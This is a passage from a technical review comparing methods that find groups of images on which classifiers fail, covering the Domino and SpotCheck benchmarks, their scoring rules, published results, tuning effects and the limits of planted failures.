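The main score in the Domino framework is precision at 10, the share of a slice's top ten images that belong to the subpopulation. Suppose the subpopulation has 200 test images, and a method returns a slice of 40 images, of which 30 are members, including nine of the top ten. Precision at 10 is 0.9, but precision over the whole slice is 30/40 = 0.75, and the method has found 30/200 = 15% of the subpopulation. The score suits an analyst who will look at the first few images and guess what they share, but it is a poor guide to whether the slice could serve as a list of images to relabel.

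The framework also scores each method by the best match among all the slices it returns. A method that returns one good slice and nine useless ones therefore scores as well as a method that returns only the good one, although the analyst has to look through all ten.

SpotCheck penalises both problems. A slice belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of its images are in that blindspot. A blindspot is covered if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Combining slices is reasonable because someone who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The two scores are

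discovery rate = covered blindspots / all blindspots,

false discovery rate = slices that belong to no blindspot / slices counted.

Plumb and colleagues calculate the false discovery rate only when a method covers at least one blindspot, and they count only as many slices from the top of the list as are needed to reach the discovery rate. The 40-image slice described above would fail both 80% thresholds.

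The same slices can score very differently under different thresholds. Suppose a classifier has blindspots A, B and C, with 120, 50 and 50 images. A method returns one slice made up of all of B and C, a second with 70 images from A, and a third with another 40 from A. With the thresholds at 80%, the last two slices together cover A (110/120 = 92%), but the first is half B and half C, so it belongs to neither. The discovery rate and the false discovery rate are both 1/3. At 50%, the first slice belongs to both B and C and covers them, so the discovery rate rises to 1 and the false discovery rate falls to 0.

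### Published results

Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 50% when they repeated their test on photographs from COCO. The classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the blindspots were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for this test because they did not know what other failures the classifiers had. Their comparison includes Barlow, a method by Singla and colleagues that uses a decision tree to look for failing groups.

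GH-ESD needed a different test because it looks for errors on individual objects. Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 photographs. Three researchers defined 42 groups of errors, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours checking which errors belonged to these groups. The team then replaced every prediction outside the groups with the correct answer.

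The table gives the main results. Those from before 2025 are history.

| Year | Tested by | Test and measure | New method | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | Eyuboglu and colleagues | Domino framework, share of planted slices identified | Domino 36% | earlier methods, at most 23% |
| 2022 (history) | Plumb and colleagues | SpotCheck, discovery rate / false discovery rate | PlaneSpot 0.88 / 0.02 | Spotlight 0.79 / 0.09, Domino 0.64 / 0.07, Barlow 0.43 / 0.03 |
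| 2022 (history) | Plumb and colleagues | COCO, discovery rate at 50% thresholds | PlaneSpot 0.48 | Domino 0.38, Spotlight 0.14, Barlow 0.09 |
| 2023 (history) | Wang and colleagues | Domino framework, natural images, precision at 10 | InfEmbed: rare 0.65, correlation 0.55, noisy 0.67 | Domino: 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 |
| 2023 (history) | Wang and colleagues | rebuilt SpotCheck, discovery rate / false discovery rate | InfEmbed 0.91 / 0.15 | PlaneSpot 0.85 / 0.07 |
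| 2025 | Yu and colleagues | Domino framework, 886 public classifiers, precision at 10 | MCSD: rare 0.61, correlation 0.47, noisy 0.61 | Domino: 0.53, 0.36, 0.52 |
| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | errors of object detectors, precision at 10 | GH-ESD 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 2026 | *CB-SLICE* | known biases in concept bottleneck models | CB-SLICE, ahead of its baselines | – |

On the X-rays and EEG recordings, InfEmbed beat Domino in five of the six combinations of data type and cause of failure. The exception was noisy labels in EEG recordings, where Domino scored 0.90 and InfEmbed 0.81. Each EEG figure is based on only ten classifiers.

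### Which numbers can be compared

Scores can usually be compared only within a row, where they mostly come from the same classifiers and matching rule. GH-ESD's 0.73 and MCSD's 0.61 are both precision at 10, but the first is for object detectors and the second for image classifiers. CB-SLICE examines bottleneck models, which make different errors from ordinary networks.

The published scores are not enough to tell whether InfEmbed or MCSD is better. Both teams used the Domino framework and natural images, but Domino itself scored differently in their tests. On rare subclasses it scored 0.40 in the test by Wang and colleagues and 0.53 in the test by Yu and colleagues. On correlations it scored 0.45 and 0.36, and on noisy labels 0.60 and 0.52. These differences of 8 to 13 points are about as large as MCSD's lead over Domino. Domino also did worse on rare subclasses than on correlations in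 the first test, but better in the second. The teams may have used different classifiers from the framework or run Domino with different settings.

InfEmbed's lead on SpotCheck is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the test with only some of the features, yet their discovery rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those Plumb and colleagues had published. Wang's group probably copied these figures instead of running the three methods on the rebuilt test. InfEmbed's discovery rate is 6 points higher than PlaneSpot's, with a stated uncertainty of 9 points, and its false discovery rate is twice PlaneSpot's.

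Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Plumb and colleagues adjusted each method on 20 extra classifiers whose blindspots they knew.

| Method | Setting | Discovery rate before | Discovery rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | weight γ, from 5 to 10 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Spotlight | minimum size, from 0.5% to 1% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| PlaneSpot | weight w of the confidence, from 0 to 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

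An analyst who does not know the failures cannot tune a method this way and should expect worse results. There may also be no single best setting. Spotlight had the same average discovery rate with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings differed in how well they found broad and narrow blindspots.

#### Tests by people with less at stake

In every row of the table, the researchers tested their own method, which they had more reason to tune carefully than the competing methods. The design of the comparisons may also have put the competitors at a disadvantage. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared GH-ESD with methods that measure errors for whole images, and adapted one of them by counting an image as wrong if any object in it was wrong.

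Part of the 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues avoids this problem, because they developed none of the three older methods they tested. Domino ranked first of the three for every cause, followed by Spotlight and then PlaneSpot, whose precision at 10 was between 0.18 and 0.29. The order in SpotCheck was the opposite. One likely reason is that a method scores higher in SpotCheck if it covers a whole group, while precision at 10 is calculated from only ten images. PlaneSpot may also depend more on careful tuning, or on the very clear failures in SpotCheck.

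In the user study described earlier, Domino's slices led to correct descriptions more often than PlaneSpot's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the researchers, Johnson and Cabrera, had helped to develop PlaneSpot, so the difference is unlikely to come from the researchers favouring their own method. Delzer and Bender's 2026 test of SpRAy used other datasets and counted correctly grouped images, so its results cannot be ranked against these.

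### What makes a failure hard to recover

Failures are harder to find when a classifier has several of them. On SpotCheck, all four methods' discovery rates fell and their false discovery rates rose as the number of blindspots increased from one to three. Plumb and colleagues also saw the discovery rate fall on COCO, and they note that earlier tests had mostly planted a single failure per classifier.

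The methods often put two blindspots into one slice. Of the pictures in blindspots that PlaneSpot failed to cover, 57% were in merged slices, compared with 39% for Barlow, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten classifiers with the worst merging, and in eight of them a person could easily see the blindspots as separate groups, so the representation was usually not the cause. A merged slice may lead a developer to look for one cause where there are two, or to fix one failure and overlook the other. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which repairing a single failure often made others worse.

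Narrow failures are also harder to find. Each feature in SpotCheck has two equally common values, so every extra feature in a blindspot's definition roughly halves the number of pictures that fit it. Barlow, Domino and PlaneSpot covered fewer blindspots as the number of features rose from five to seven, but Spotlight did not, perhaps because its minimum size of 1% suited small groups. On COCO, all four methods had more trouble with narrow groups, such as elephants with people, than with broader ones, such as zebras.

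Some failures are hard to find because the representation does not separate them. All four methods were worse at finding blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Image networks learn to recognise an object wherever it appears, so their representations probably contain little information about its position.

No representation was best on every dataset. Spotlight and PlaneSpot use the classifier's own representation, while Domino and Barlow use outside models. On SpotCheck, the results of Spotlight and PlaneSpot depended less on which features defined a blindspot than those of the other two. On photographs, Domino overtook Spotlight. Further tests showed that this was partly due to Domino's use of CLIP, which was trained on photographs much like those in COCO and had probably seen few drawings of striped squares like those in SpotCheck.

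Keeping more dimensions did not help PlaneSpot. In a separate test on 50 SpotCheck classifiers, its discovery rate was 0.85 with two dimensions and 0.86 with four, but only 0.53 with 16. The reduction method also mattered, as two dimensions from PCA gave 0.70. In these tests, clustering in too many dimensions was therefore a bigger problem than losing information in a two-dimensional map.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

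The most obvious objection to these tests is that planted failures are unusually clear-cut. A SpotCheck classifier misclassifies almost every picture in its blindspots and almost none outside them. By contrast, the pneumothorax classifier described earlier still had an AUC of 0.77 on patients without drains.

Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ways to plant a failure, with 50 intended sets of blindspots.

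| Training pictures in the blindspots | Classifiers that learned all the intended blindspots |
|---|---|
| half have the wrong label | 36 of 50 |
| 30% have the wrong label | 5 of 50 |
| left out of training entirely | 0 of 50 |

The last row is a problem for the benchmark because missing training data is a common explanation for real failures. A classifier that has never seen a striped orange square next to text can apparently still recognise it from other squares, because the pictures are so simple. SpotCheck therefore had to rely on completely wrong labels, which are a much less common cause. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether this affects their results. The Domino framework is more realistic, since its failures can be as small as 10 points and at most 30% of a subclass has wrong labels.

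Planted failures also tend to match properties that encoders represent well. To plant a failure in existing photographs, researchers need a label for it, such as "wearing glasses" or the name of a kind of animal, and CLIP's training captions mention the same sorts of things. A faint trace left by a scanner has no such label, so it will rarely appear in a benchmark, and CLIP may not represent it. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise benchmarks built from recorded attributes for overlooking failures that the attributes do not capture. The test for GH-ESD starts from real errors rather than planted ones, but it uses only groups that three experts could recognise and put into words. This probably favours GH-ESD, which also works by proposing descriptions in words.

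The overall score of 36% also depends on the mix of causes. Eyuboglu and colleagues list 13 failures from earlier research, of which seven came from correlations, five from rare subclasses and one from noisy labels. In their framework, 57% of the classifiers have a correlation, 16% a rare subclass and 26% noisy labels. Compared with the list, the score gives too little weight to rare subclasses, which Eyuboglu and colleagues found the hardest of the three to recover.

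A benchmark can also score a method too low. If the method returns a real failure that nobody planted, the benchmark counts it as a mistake. The planted failure can also have the wrong boundaries. For example, a classifier that does badly on pictures of elephants with people may fail only on a smaller group of those pictures, and a method that returns exactly that group could lose points for missing the rest. Simulating the predictions, or replacing those outside the planted failure with correct answers, removes most of this ambiguity. But replacing them also removes the scattered errors that make a real search difficult.

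The main argument for planted failures is that researchers can count the ones a method misses. Suppose a method returns six slices for a real classifier, and tests on new data confirm all six. The classifier could have seven failures or 70, and nobody can check every coherent group in a large dataset to find out. Researchers know the total when they plant the failures themselves, and they can vary the number, size and type of failure while keeping everything else the same.

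The evidence is more convincing for trends than for absolute scores. The methods had difficulty on both drawings and photographs when a classifier had several failures or narrow ones. But PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.88 on drawings and only 0.48 on photographs, even though the thresholds for photographs were looser. The photograph results also include only the 65 of 90 classifiers that learned all the intended blindspots. Plumb and colleagues warn against using a SpotCheck score to predict performance on realistic data.

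In PlaneSpot's maps of several large image datasets, several failures that earlier research had documented appeared as separate groups. Many of them formed small clusters or unusual shapes, though, and a standard clustering algorithm would probably not have returned them.
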